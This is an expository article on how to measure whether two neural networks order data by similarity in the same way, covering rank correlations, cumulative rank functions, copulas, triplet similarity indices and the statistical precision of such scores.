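# Do Two Models Rank Data by Similarity in the Same Way? Rank-Agreement Measures and Representational Similarity Analysis

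## What does it mean for two models to order data by similarity in the same way?

Rank-agreement measures compare two trained models by the order in which each arranges data by similarity. Suppose both models process the same collection of photographs, including one of a cat. Each model implies an order of the other photographs, from most to least similar to the cat photograph. If the two orders match for this photograph, and for every other photograph used as the reference, the models order the data by similarity in the same way. Usually the orders match only in part, and the measures quantify how closely they agree. These measures belong to a larger family of methods for comparing the internal representations of neural networks and brains. The best-known of these methods are representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which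 is standard in machine learning.

### From inputs to vectors

A neural network is a chain of functions, its layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), writes the chain as $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$ and cuts it off at some layer $l$. The output of that layer is the model's representation of the input, a vector with one entry for each unit in the layer. $N$ inputs therefore give a table with $N$ rows and one column per unit. Some models exist only to produce such vectors. OpenAI, which sells access to several, calls the vectors embeddings and treats a small distance between two embeddings as a sign that the texts are closely related.

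Two models' vectors cannot be meaningfully compared entry by entry. The vectors often differ in length. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024), a comparison of embedding models, includes models with 1,536, 3,072 and 4,096 entries per vector. Even when the lengths match, the order of the units is arbitrary. If the units of a layer are shuffled and the next layer is rewired to match, the network still computes the same function, though entry 7 may now hold what entry 212 used to hold. Nothing makes two training runs from different random starting points arrive at the same order.

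Rotation causes a deeper problem. Multiplying every vector in a layer by the same rotation matrix need not change the network's behaviour, because a linear layer directly afterwards can undo the rotation. But each new entry mixes many old ones, so reordering the entries cannot recover the match. Klabunde and colleagues mention, as an exception, word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotation would destroy those meanings. For most networks, though, nobody knows what an individual entry encodes. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) say in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that one cannot even specify what the two systems ought to agree about.

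### Relations between inputs

We can avoid the problem by comparing relations between items. We measure how close the cat is to a dog and to a lorry in model A, do the same in model B, and then compare the results. Shuffling or rotating the units does not change the distances or angles between vectors. The two models can also have different numbers of units, since each distance is a single number however long the vectors are.

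This has a drawback, which is the subject of Khaous and Wisniewski's paper. Once the coordinates are gone, the models can be compared only by how they arrange the chosen inputs, and a different choice can change the result. Two models might order household pets alike and X-rays quite differently. Any score therefore depends on the data distribution, meaning the source of the inputs, as well as on the two models. For this reason, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, distinguish the score on a finite sample from what they call population similarity, the value that the expected score approaches as the sample grows without limit.

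Someone also has to choose the similarity function, the rule that gives a number for how alike two inputs are to a model. Three are common. For vectors $u$ and $v$, the inner product $u \cdot v$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The cosine, $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, divides the inner product by both lengths, so that only the angle counts. Euclidean distance, $\|u - v\|$, is the straight-line distance, and here a smaller number means more alike. The choice can change the order completely. Let the anchor, the point from which one measures all the others, be $a = (1, 0)$:

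| Point | Inner product with $a$ | Cosine with $a$ | Euclidean distance from $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = (3, 0)$ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| $c = (1, 1)$ | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| $d = (4, 4)$ | 4 | 0.71 | 5 |

Cosine similarity ranks $b$ closest to the anchor $a$, Euclidean distance ranks $c$ closest, and the inner product ranks $d$ closest. The inner product even ranks $d$ as more similar to $a$ than $a$ is to itself, because $d$ is long. The three measures give the same ranking when all vectors have length 1. In that case $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u \cdot v$, so a larger inner product always means a smaller distance. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* states that cosine and Euclidean distance give identical rankings for the company's embeddings, which have length 1 by default. Activations from the middle of a network are not guaranteed to have length 1.

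### Why ranks and not raw similarities

Even with the same similarity function, two models can use very different parts of its scale. In the forum thread *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold lists scores from one text-embedding model of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read", 0.85 for "beautiful" and "wound", and 0.82 for "here" and the random string "ajkshdk". Another thread, *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, reports scores from a different model of only 0.31 for "cat" and "mouse" and 0.04 for "cat" and "clock". If the scores were directly comparable across the two models, "here" would be more similar to a random string than "cat" is to "mouse".

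According to the Hugging Face documentation for one such model, *E5-large*, its cosines cluster between about 0.7 and 1.0 because the training objective uses a low "temperature" of 0.01. The objective rewards scoring matching texts above non-matching ones, but it first divides each score by the temperature, so a gap of 0.05 counts as a gap of 5. Small gaps are therefore enough, and training does little to spread the scores out. The documentation adds that search depends on the relative order of the scores, not their absolute values.

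Ranks record only this order. We fix an anchor and number the other points from the least similar to it (rank 1) to the most similar (rank $n$). Some authors start from the most similar point instead, which doesn't change the agreement between two models as long as both are ranked in the same direction. Two points that are equally similar to the anchor are tied, as $c$ and $d$ are under the cosine in the table. Tied points usually each get the mid-rank, which is the average of the positions they occupy. Here $c$ and $d$ share positions 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5, and $b$ gets 3.

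Suppose we apply a strictly increasing function $g$ to all of a model's similarities. Then $g(s) > g(t)$ exactly when $s > t$. A rank is a count of such comparisons, so no rank changes. If each ranking involves a single anchor, the function can also differ from one anchor to the next.

Two models can order data identically and still differ in their raw similarity values. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between those values can also miss the agreement in order, because it reaches 1 only when the relation is a straight line. If one model gives four points the similarities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and another gives the same points 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the Pearson correlation is about 0.82, although the two orders are identical. In *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025) list this dependence on the scale and sensitivity to outliers among the well-known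 shortcomings of Pearson's coefficient.

Ranks discard the size of the gaps between similarities. A difference of 0.0001 counts as much as a difference of 0.5, so in a model whose scores are tightly bunched, very small differences may decide many comparisons. Soares and colleagues defend ranks despite this loss, arguing that the number of comparisons grows with the cube of the number of points, which sharply restricts the arrangements that can satisfy all of them. They also cite a theorem that, under suitable conditions and in the limit of infinitely many points, the comparisons determine the arrangement up to rotation, reflection, shift and uniform rescaling. In a finite sample without ties, however, the points can always be moved slightly without reversing any comparison, so two models can order the data identically and still differ somewhat in geometry.

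### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Two coefficients do most of the work of comparing rankings. Let $P_i$ and $Q_i$ be the ranks of point $i$ in models A and B. For rankings without ties, Spearman's rho is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (P_i - Q_i)^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

It adds up how far each point moves between the two rankings, with each move squared. Kendall's tau works from pairs of points. With $s_i$ and $t_i$ for the similarity of point $i$ to the anchor in models A and B, and with $\operatorname{sgn}$ equal to 1, 0 or −1 for a positive, zero or negative number, it is

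$$\tau = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \operatorname{sgn}(s_i - s_j)\,\operatorname{sgn}(t_i - t_j).$$

Kendall's tau counts the pairs that both models put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Like Spearman's rho, it runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and averages 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

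An invented example shows where they part. The anchor is "cat", and three models rank five other words (5 = most similar):

| Model | dog | mouse | house | clock | cloud | ρ with A | τ with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Models B and C each reverse two of the ten pairs in A's ranking, so tau is the same for both. Rho is lower for C because C drops "dog" two places, and one long move lowers rho more than several short ones. Tau and rho can differ by much more than they do here. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) collects bounds showing that a tau of 0.6 in a large sample is compatible with any rho from 0.4 to 0.92. A "rank correlation of 0.6" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient was used.

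When rankings contain ties, the short formula for rho no longer holds, and one computes the Pearson correlation of the mid-ranks instead. In tau, a tied pair adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the denominator, so a ranking with ties scores below 1 even against itself. The common correction, tau-b, divides tau by $\sqrt{\tau(A,A)\,\tau(B,B)}$, where $\tau(A,A)$ is the score of A's ranking against itself. Pohle and colleagues prefer Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which leaves out tied pairs, because tau-b can still be below 1 when the dependence is as strong as the ties allow.

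### Similar representations, similar outputs, similar computation

All of this concerns representational similarity, which is how alike two models' internal activations are. Functional similarity is how alike their outputs are, such as the probabilities that two image classifiers give to "cat" and "dog". Outputs can be compared column by column, since the column for "cat" means the same thing in both models. Measures built for representations would give wrong results on outputs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure ignoring column order would treat two classifiers as equivalent when each is certain of a different class.

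Comparing two models' outputs gives only partial evidence about whether their representations are similar, and vice versa. If the outputs differ markedly, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that this can happen even when both models come arbitrarily close to maximising the likelihood, the probability they assign to the data. The proof does not establish how often this happens in practice. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, wider networks tended to have more similar representations. For embedding models, the two kinds of similarity are nearly the same, because the output is the representation vector.

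Two models can agree on what is similar without computing in the same way. A lookup table that stores a network's vectors for 10,000 photographs matches the network's rankings perfectly on those photographs, from every anchor, but it only retrieves stored numbers. Nor does disagreement in rankings show that two models compute differently. If one multiplies the activations of one unit by 100 and divides its outgoing weights by 100, the network's outputs do not change, but Euclidean distances in that layer now depend almost entirely on that unit, and the rankings may look quite different.

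Someone choosing an embedding model for a search system mostly needs to know whether the candidates return similar results. *Beyond Benchmarks* measures this by comparing the passages that two models retrieve for the same query, first by how much the two sets overlap and then by whether the shared passages appear in the same order. If the lists match, the buyer can choose the cheaper model without knowing how either one works.

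Neuroscientists usually compare two systems to learn whether they work by similar principles. They may record from the same brain region in two animals, or compare a brain with an artificial network. Alex Williams, who works on similarity measures, argues in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that similarity scores matter only insofar as they point towards computational mechanisms. He uses the kidney as an example. Mammals with a thicker inner kidney region produce more concentrated urine, and that correlation was useful because it helped to confirm how the organ concentrates urine. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside AI models, have a similar interest. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes representations as a tractable way to compare the inductive biases of different models, meaning their built-in leanings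 towards some solutions over others. These questions also arise in the debate over whether large models are converging on a common representation of the world.

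## How does an empirical cumulative rank function measure agreement?

The meaning of a rank depends on how many photographs are ranked. The 40th most similar photograph to the cat is a close match in a collection of 10,000 but a poor one in a collection of 50. Dividing each rank by the number of photographs corrects for this. The result estimates the share of the whole data distribution that a model places at least as close to the anchor as that photograph. A cumulative rank function gives this share for every anchor and every other point, and the differences between two models' shares measure how well the models agree.

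### From ranks to shares

Let $s_A(x, y)$ be the similarity that model A assigns to $x$ and $y$. Fix an anchor $x$ and a point $y$, and draw a third point $z$ at random from the data. The cumulative rank function is the probability that $z$ is no more similar to $x$ than $y$ is:

$$F_A(x, y) = P_z\big[\,s_A(x, z) \le s_A(x, y)\,\big].$$

If the anchor is the cat photograph and a lynx has $F_A = 0.98$, then 98% of the data is no more similar to the cat than the lynx is, according to model A. With a sample $z_1, \dots, z_n$ in place of the full distribution, the probability becomes a count:

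$$\hat F_A(x, y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,s_A(x, z_k) \le s_A(x, y)\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. When $y$ belongs to the sample and nothing ties with it, the sum is simply $y$'s rank, counted from the least similar point.

The function is not symmetric, even if the similarity is. Suppose a collection of pet photographs includes one X-ray. One of the pet photographs must be closest to the X-ray, so that photograph has a value of 1 when the X-ray is the anchor. When that photograph is the anchor, the X-ray may rank last, with a value near 0. Agreement scores therefore use ordered pairs, which distinguish the anchor from the other point.

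"Empirical cumulative rank function" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2025) come closest to the whole construction in *Feature Representation Transferring to Lightweight Models via Perception Coherence*, where they train small networks to imitate large ones. They call $F_A$ and $F_B$ "cumulative functions" and define them using dissimilarities, so the ranking runs in the opposite direction.

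The cumulative rank function is closely related to what statisticians call the distance profile. Dubey, Chen and Müller (2022), in *Metric Statistics*, define the profile of a point $\omega$ as $F_\omega(t) = P(d(\omega, X) \le t)$, the share of the data within distance $t$ of $\omega$. The dissimilarity form of the cumulative rank function is the profile of $x$ evaluated at the distance from $x$ to $y$. A profile alone cannot show whether two models agree, because it gives the share of points within each distance but not which points they are. The cat photograph could have the same profile in both models even if its nearest neighbour is a lynx in one and a lorry in the other. Within a single space, Dubey and colleagues prove that the profiles of all points together determine the distribution of the data, under a condition on the distance. Without that condition, the result can fail. *Distance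 Profile Embedding for Independence and Conditional Independence Testing of Random Objects* (2026) cites a 1971 counterexample in which two different distributions have identical profiles.

### Why two models share a scale

If no two points tie in their similarity to a fixed anchor $x$, then $F_A(x, Y)$ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 for a randomly drawn point $Y$. For example, the points with a value of at most 0.3 are the 30% of the data least similar to the anchor, and the same reasoning applies to any other value between 0 and 1. Statistics textbooks call this result the probability integral transform. In a sample of $n$ points, the values are $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, each occurring once.

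The argument requires no assumption about the raw similarities. Even if a model's cosine similarities are tightly bunched, a cumulative rank of 0.9 means that a point is at least as similar to the anchor as 90% of the data.

The scale also adjusts from anchor to anchor within one model. A cosine of 0.8 may be ordinary where points crowd together, but in a sparse region it may belong only to the nearest neighbour. Nguyen and colleagues argue for ranks over an earlier imitation method that passes every distance through the same Gaussian curve, because a curve of fixed width cannot adapt to local density.

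### The two rankings as a copula

Let $U = F_A(x, Y)$ and $V = F_B(x, Y)$ for the same random point $Y$. Each is uniform whatever the model, so only the way they vary together contains information about agreement. Suppose we plot every photograph in a unit square, with $U$ on the horizontal axis and $V$ on the vertical axis. The photographs lie on the rising diagonal if the two models order them the same way, lie on the falling diagonal if the orders are opposite, and fill the square evenly if the orders are unrelated.

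A joint distribution whose two components are each uniform is called a copula. For the anchor $x$ it is

$$C_x(u, v) = P(U \le u,\; V \le v).$$

Let $G_A(s)$ be the share of points whose similarity to $x$ in model A is at most $s$, and define $G_B(t)$ likewise for model B. By Sklar's theorem (1959), the share of points with similarity at most $s$ in A and at most $t$ in B is $C_x(G_A(s), G_B(t))$, where $C_x$ is a copula. If both models' similarities are continuous, only one copula fits. The joint behaviour of the similarities therefore has three parts: A's scale, B's scale and the copula. Changes that preserve a model's ranks affect only its scale, so the copula is the natural object to study.

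In *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021) use the theorem in this way to compare distance measures on one data set, such as distances built from different descriptions of the same materials. Their "copula variable" is the share of the data within a given distance of a point, which they estimate by dividing a rank by the number of points. The information imbalance, a score based on nearest neighbours, comes from the same variable.

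*A consistent multivariate test of association based on ranks of distances* (Heller, Heller and Gorfine, 2012) presents a test of whether two sets of measurements on the same items are related at all. The test in effect also estimates the copula. For each ordered pair of items $(i, j)$, it sorts the remaining $N - 2$ items into a two-by-two table, according to whether they are at least as close to $i$ as $j$ is in the first space and in the second. The share of items that are close in both spaces is an estimate of the copula at one point. If the spaces were unrelated, this share would be near the product of the share close in the first space and the share close in the second. The test computes a chi-squared statistic for the departure from that product in each table, then sums it over all $N(N-1)$ tables.

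With 50 points scattered around a circle, the method detected the relation between the two coordinates in 99% of simulations, while distance covariance, an established alternative, never detected it. But the method tests for dependence, which is broader than agreement. If model B exactly reversed A's order from every anchor, the chi-squared statistics would be as large as for identical orders. A measure of agreement has to increase specifically with closeness to the rising diagonal.

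### Scores from differences

A point's distance from the rising diagonal depends on $U - V$, the difference between its two values. Two natural measures of disagreement are the mean absolute difference, $E|U - V|$, and the mean squared difference, $E[(U - V)^2]$. Both are 0 when the orders are identical.

If the two orders are unrelated, $U$ and $V$ are independent. Their mean absolute difference is $1/3$, the average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1. A uniform variable has variance $1/12$, so their mean squared difference is $1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6$.

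The squared version leads directly to Spearman's rho. For any two uniform variables,

$$E[(U - V)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(U) + \operatorname{Var}(V) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(U, V) = \tfrac{1}{6} - 2\operatorname{Cov}(U, V).$$

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation of $U$ and $V$, which is the covariance divided by $1/12$. Solving the equation for the covariance and multiplying by 12 gives

$$\rho_x = 1 - 6\,E\big[(F_A(x, Y) - F_B(x, Y))^2\big].$$

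In a sample of $n$ points, the mean squared difference must first be multiplied by $n^2/(n^2 - 1)$ for the result to match the usual formula for rho. The correction is negligible beyond a few dozen points.

| Order in model B | Mean absolute difference | Mean squared difference | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated to A | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A's top and bottom halves swapped | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
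| Reverse of A | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1 |

The third row shows a weakness of the absolute version. If B moves A's bottom half above its top half but keeps the order within each half, every point moves by exactly half the list. The mean absolute difference is then as large as it can be, the same as for a complete reversal. Yet B still orders every pair within the same half as A does, and those make up just under half of all pairs.

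Chance values also affect how to interpret published scores. Nguyen and colleagues subtract the mean absolute difference from 1 and call the result the perception coherence level, which is 1 for identical orders and 0.667 for unrelated ones. In one experiment, they trained a network with three convolutional layers to imitate ResNet-18, a much larger network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The student's coherence with its teacher was 0.792, which is only 0.38 on a scale where chance is 0 and identity is 1. A student with a single layer scored 0.702, or 0.10 after the same rescaling. The two students differed widely at retrieving photographs of the same class, with a mean average precision of 54% for the larger and 17% for the smaller.

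Nguyen and colleagues also followed one student through ten stages of training on an artificial two-class problem. Coherence rose from 0.841 to 0.956 and accuracy from 82% to 90%, and the two had a correlation of 0.92. Since all ten stages come from one training run, anything that improves with training would show a similar correlation with accuracy.

A small mean difference limits how often the models can seriously contradict each other. Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, and a constant for it follows from a short argument. Suppose A and B put two points in opposite orders, and the points' values in B differ by at least $\varepsilon$. Then the absolute differences between A and B at the two points must sum to at least $\varepsilon$. If the mean absolute difference is $D$, the expected sum is $2D$, so by Markov's inequality at most a share $2D/\varepsilon$ of pairs can meet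 both conditions. For $D = 0.02$, at most 20% of pairs can be in opposite orders with a gap of 0.2 or more. For the CIFAR-10 student, $D$ is 0.208 and the bound exceeds 100% for any gap below 0.42, so it guarantees very little.

Both difference scores treat the top and bottom of the ranking alike, which may not suit a search system. If a document is the closest of a million in model A and has the value 0.99 in model B, the difference is only 0.01, even though about 10,000 documents come before it in B. In *Weighting by Tying*, Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023) address this problem for rank correlations by letting the user give each step between neighbouring positions a weight from 0 to 1. The separation of two positions is the sum of the weights between them, capped at 1. If the steps from position 4 to position 7 have weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the separation is 0.8, and reversing items at those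 positions counts for less than a full reversal. If the weights are 1 among the first $k$ positions and 0 below them, the measure ignores the order of everything after the top $k$.

### An example with five candidates

Suppose an anchor has five candidate neighbours, with these invented similarities:

| Candidate | Similarity in A | Similarity in B | $\hat F_A$ | $\hat F_B$ | Absolute difference |
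|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| b | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| e | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The raw similarities differ by 0.44 on average, mostly because model B's similarities are all at least 0.90. On the rank scale, the mean absolute difference is $0.8/5 = 0.16$. Both models rank the same candidate closest, but they order b and c differently, as well as d and e.

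The mean squared difference is $4 \times 0.04 / 5 = 0.032$. Multiplying by the small-sample factor $25/24$ gives 0.0333, so $\rho = 1 - 6 \times 0.0333 = 0.8$. The same two swaps leave eight pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is $(8 - 2)/10 = 0.6$.

The sum of absolute rank differences, here 4, is known as Spearman's footrule. Its average over unrelated rankings of $n$ items is $(n^2 - 1)/3$, a formula that *Developing Parameter-Reduction Methods on a Biophysical Model of Auditory Hair Cells* (2023) uses to compare two rankings of 15 model parameters. For five candidates the average is 8, which corresponds to a mean difference of 0.32, twice the example's 0.16. Still, 17 of the 120 possible orders of five items differ from A's order by 4 or less, so a random order would agree at least this well about 14% of the time.

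The hair-cell paper mistakes rarity for closeness. Its footrule was 2.6 standard deviations below the chance average, around the 0.5th percentile, and the paper concluded from this that the two rankings were "about 99.5% similar". But the percentile means only that unrelated rankings are seldom this close. With 1,000 items, a rho of 0.1 is more than three standard deviations above the chance average, even though it indicates only weak agreement.

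### From one anchor to many

Two models can agree on the ranking from one anchor and disagree from another. Suppose model A places four items on a line at 0, 2, 3 and 5, and model B places them at 0, 2, −3 and 5. From the first item, the distances to the others are 2, 3 and 5 in both models, so the rankings are identical. From the second item, the third is the nearest in A and the furthest in B.

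One usually computes the score for many anchors and averages the results. Since every anchor's values have the same mean and variance, the average of the within-anchor Spearman coefficients equals 1 minus 6 times the mean squared difference over all ordered pairs. This equality does not hold for a pooled ranking of raw similarities, because anchors in crowded regions would take up most of the top places.

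Heller and Heller (2016), in *Multivariate tests of association based on univariate tests*, study the same step for tests of dependence. They prove that if two random vectors are dependent, their distances from almost any choice of centre points are also dependent. One centre is therefore enough to detect a relation given unlimited data, but the choice can matter when data are limited, so they recommend combining several centres, for instance by taking the average or maximum of the separate statistics. They call the sample points arguably the most natural centres. They also show that averaging over centres adds one point to each comparison, so that Kendall's tau, which compares two points at a time, becomes an average over triplets of a centre and two other points.

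The mean rho doesn't show how agreement varies across anchors. A mean of 0.5 could come from a rho near 0.5 at every anchor, or from perfect agreement at half of them and none at the other half. In the second case, the models might agree about pets but not at all about X-rays. The spread of scores across anchors distinguishes these cases, and a list of the lowest-scoring anchors shows which inputs the models agree on least.

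Some of the spread between anchors comes from sampling alone. If two models' rankings are unrelated, rho varies around 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n - 1}$, which is 0.5 with five comparison points and about 0.03 with 1,000. Differences between anchors therefore mean little in small samples. Real differences should tend to cluster. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if coherence is high throughout a region, it is rarely much lower at points just outside. Their proof requires the triangle inequality, which Euclidean distance satisfies but one minus the cosine does not.

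### Computing the score

Given two models and a sample of inputs, the procedure is short:

1. Run both models on all inputs and store the representations.
2. Pick an anchor and compute its similarity to each of the $n$ other points, once in each model.
3. Sort each list, convert positions to ranks and divide by $n$.
4. Average the absolute or squared differences between the two sets of values.
5. Repeat for the other anchors, then report the mean and the spread.

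Step 2 takes about $n \times d$ multiplications per anchor for representations with $d$ entries, and sorting takes about $n \log n$ comparisons. If all 10,000 points in a sample serve as anchors and $d$ is 1,000, step 2 takes about 100 billion multiplications per model, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. Memory use stays low because each anchor's list can be discarded once its score is computed. For larger collections, a random subset of anchors gives an unbiased estimate of the average score.

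Checking every pair of points for every anchor would take on the order of $n^3$ steps. Heller, Heller and Gorfine reduce this to the order of $n^2 \log n$ in their test by sorting. For each anchor, they sort the points by distance in the first space, then count how many pairs are out of order in the second. Kendall's tau can be computed from the same count.

Training a model to agree with another takes more computation. Ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no gradient for training to follow. Nguyen and colleagues replace each yes-or-no comparison with a smooth S-shaped function of the difference between two distances. A point's soft rank is the sum of these functions over all the other points, and a batch of $B$ inputs takes on the order of $B^3$ operations. Training minimizes the mean squared difference between the two models' soft ranks, which in effect raises the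 within-anchor Spearman correlation. On a subset of a bird-photograph data set, this method achieved a mean average precision of 28%, compared with 19% for the best rival method.

#### The anchor's match with itself

Step 2 leaves out the anchor for a reason. Every point is its own nearest neighbour in both models, so including it adds a guaranteed agreement. The estimator of Nguyen and colleagues does include it, and their scores rise sharply in small batches. They attribute this to the limited information in such batches, but the bias has a simple source. In a batch of $B$ points, the anchor contributes a difference of 0 and the other $B - 1$ points share the remaining ranks. By the footrule formula, unrelated rankings then have a mean absolute difference of $\frac{1}{3}(1 - 2/B)$ instead of $1/3$. Correcting for this removes nearly all of the effect in their CIFAR-10 results:

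| Batch size | Reported coherence | Coherence of unrelated rankings | Rescaled (chance = 0, identity = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.833 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.838 | 0.750 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.708 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.797 | 0.677 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 (all) | 0.792 | 0.667 | 0.38 |

#### Ties

Exact ties are rare among real-valued activations, but duplicated inputs, heavy rounding and binary representations all produce them. The sign $\le$ in the definition gives every point in a tied group the value of the group's highest position. The values are then no longer uniform, and their average is above one half. Counting tied points at half weight restores the average:

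$$F_A^{\text{mid}}(x, y) = P_z[s_A(x, z) < s_A(x, y)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_z[s_A(x, z) = s_A(x, y)].$$

In a sample this equals the mid-rank minus one half, divided by $n$.

Even with mid-ranks, difference scores overstate the agreement between any working model and a failed model that assigns every pair of inputs the same similarity. Every point from the failed model has the value 0.5, while the working model's values are uniform. The mean absolute difference is therefore $1/4$, which is better than the chance value of $1/3$. The mean squared difference is $1/12$, so the formula $1 - 6\,E[(U - V)^2]$ yields 0.5, which suggests moderate agreement. The Pearson correlation of the mid-ranks avoids this error because it is undefined when one side never varies. Breaking ties at random also avoids it by returning the failed model to chance level.

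Ties also make the copula ambiguous, because Sklar's theorem allows several copulas for the same discrete data (Hurley, 2025, *Completing and studentising Spearman's correlation in the presence of ties*). A score therefore depends partly on how one handles ties, and anyone reporting scores for coarse or binary representations should say how they handled them.

### How precise is the estimate?

For one anchor and one point, $\hat F_A$ is an average of $n$ yes-or-no outcomes. Its standard error is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 0.016 with 1,000 comparison points. But an agreement score uses the function at many points, and some errors will be larger than others. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest of them. For a fixed anchor and $n$ independently drawn comparison points,

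$$P\Big(\sup_y \big|\hat F_A(x, y) - F_A(x, y)\big| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / (2n)}$. With $n = 1{,}000$, the whole estimated function therefore lies within 0.043 of the true one with at least 95% probability. With 100 points the margin is 0.136, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400 points. The bound holds for any model and any number of dimensions because it concerns only the one-dimensional list of similarities to the anchor. Heller and Heller likewise apply it to distances from a centre point.

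The margin of error grows slowly as we cover more anchors at once. To have 95% confidence in 1,000 anchors together, we divide the 5% error allowance by 1,000, which widens the margin from 0.043 to 0.073. Dubey and colleagues prove convergence over all possible anchors simultaneously, with errors that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their theorem requires that the distances from each anchor have a well-behaved density and that the space is not too complex. A bounded region of ordinary vector space meets the second condition.

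The average over anchors uses 999,000 ordered pairs from a sample of 1,000 inputs, but the pairs are not independent. If model B represents one photograph oddly, all 999 comparisons from that photograph are likely to disagree with A's, and the photograph also appears in the wrong place in the other 999 rankings. The sample contains only 1,000 independent draws, so treating the pairs as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 30.

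In their convergence proof, Nguyen and colleagues split the difference between the models on a pair $(x, y)$ into an overall mean, a part that depends on $x$ alone, a part that depends on $y$ alone and a remainder. Averaging over all pairs averages the two single-input parts over only $B$ inputs, so the expected error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{B}$ rather than the $1/B$ expected from $B^2$ independent pairs. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many inputs, or about sixteen times as many pairs. The proof treats the sums of the two single-input parts as independent although they run over the same inputs, but correcting this changes only a constant.

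Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole inputs, with all their comparisons, rather than individual pairs. The standard bootstrap draws with replacement, so it copies some inputs, and each copy is a perfect neighbour of its original in both models. The resampled scores are then too high unless one drops the comparisons between copies. When data is plentiful, it is simpler to give each anchor its own fresh set of comparison points. This makes the anchors' scores independent, so the ordinary standard error of their mean is valid.

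## What do triplet counts and nearest-neighbour scores measure?

The difference scores of the previous section depend on how far each point moves between two models' rankings. Other published measures summarise the same rankings differently. Some count the pairs of points that both models put in the same order, and others look only at each anchor's nearest neighbours. In the earlier example with five candidates, model A ranks them a, b, c, d, e from nearest to furthest, and model B ranks them a, c, b, e, d. The models agree on eight of the ten pairs and on the nearest candidate, but they share only one of the two nearest. (In this section, rank 1 means the nearest point.)

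### Counting triplets

Soares and colleagues define the triplet similarity index (TSI) as the share of triplets on which two models agree. A triplet consists of an anchor $i$ and two other points, $j$ and $k$. The models agree if the same one of the two is closer to the anchor in both. With $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the distances in the two models,

$$\mathrm{TSI} = P_{i,j,k}\Big[\operatorname{sgn}\big(d_A(i,j) - d_A(i,k)\big) = \operatorname{sgn}\big(d_B(i,j) - d_B(i,k)\big)\Big].$$

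For a single anchor, this is the share of pairs in the same order. Kendall's tau is that share minus the share in opposite orders. Without ties the two shares add up to 1, so the first must be $(1 + \tau)/2$. Averaging over anchors gives

$$\mathrm{TSI} = \frac{1 + \bar\tau}{2},$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the mean within-anchor tau. In the five-candidate example, tau is 0.6 and the share is 0.8. TSI therefore contains the same information as the mean tau, but it is easier to interpret, because a TSI of 0.8 means that the models agree on 80% of triplets.

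Unrelated models have an expected TSI of 1/2. Since $j$ and $k$ come from the same distribution, each model is equally likely to put either one closer, so the orderings from two independent models match half the time. This holds for any sample size, number of dimensions or distribution. When Soares and colleagues scored pairs of unrelated random point sets, TSI stayed at about 0.5 as they varied the number of points and then the number of dimensions.

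Ties change the chance value. TSI counts a tie as agreement only if both models have it, so if ties occur with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, unrelated models score $p_A p_B + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p_A)(1 - p_B)$ on average. With 10% ties in each model, the chance value is 0.415. A failed model that puts all points at the same distance scores 0 against any model without ties. The squared-difference score gives such a model a misleading 0.5. TSI avoids this, but a very low TSI can result from either reversed rankings or no ranking.

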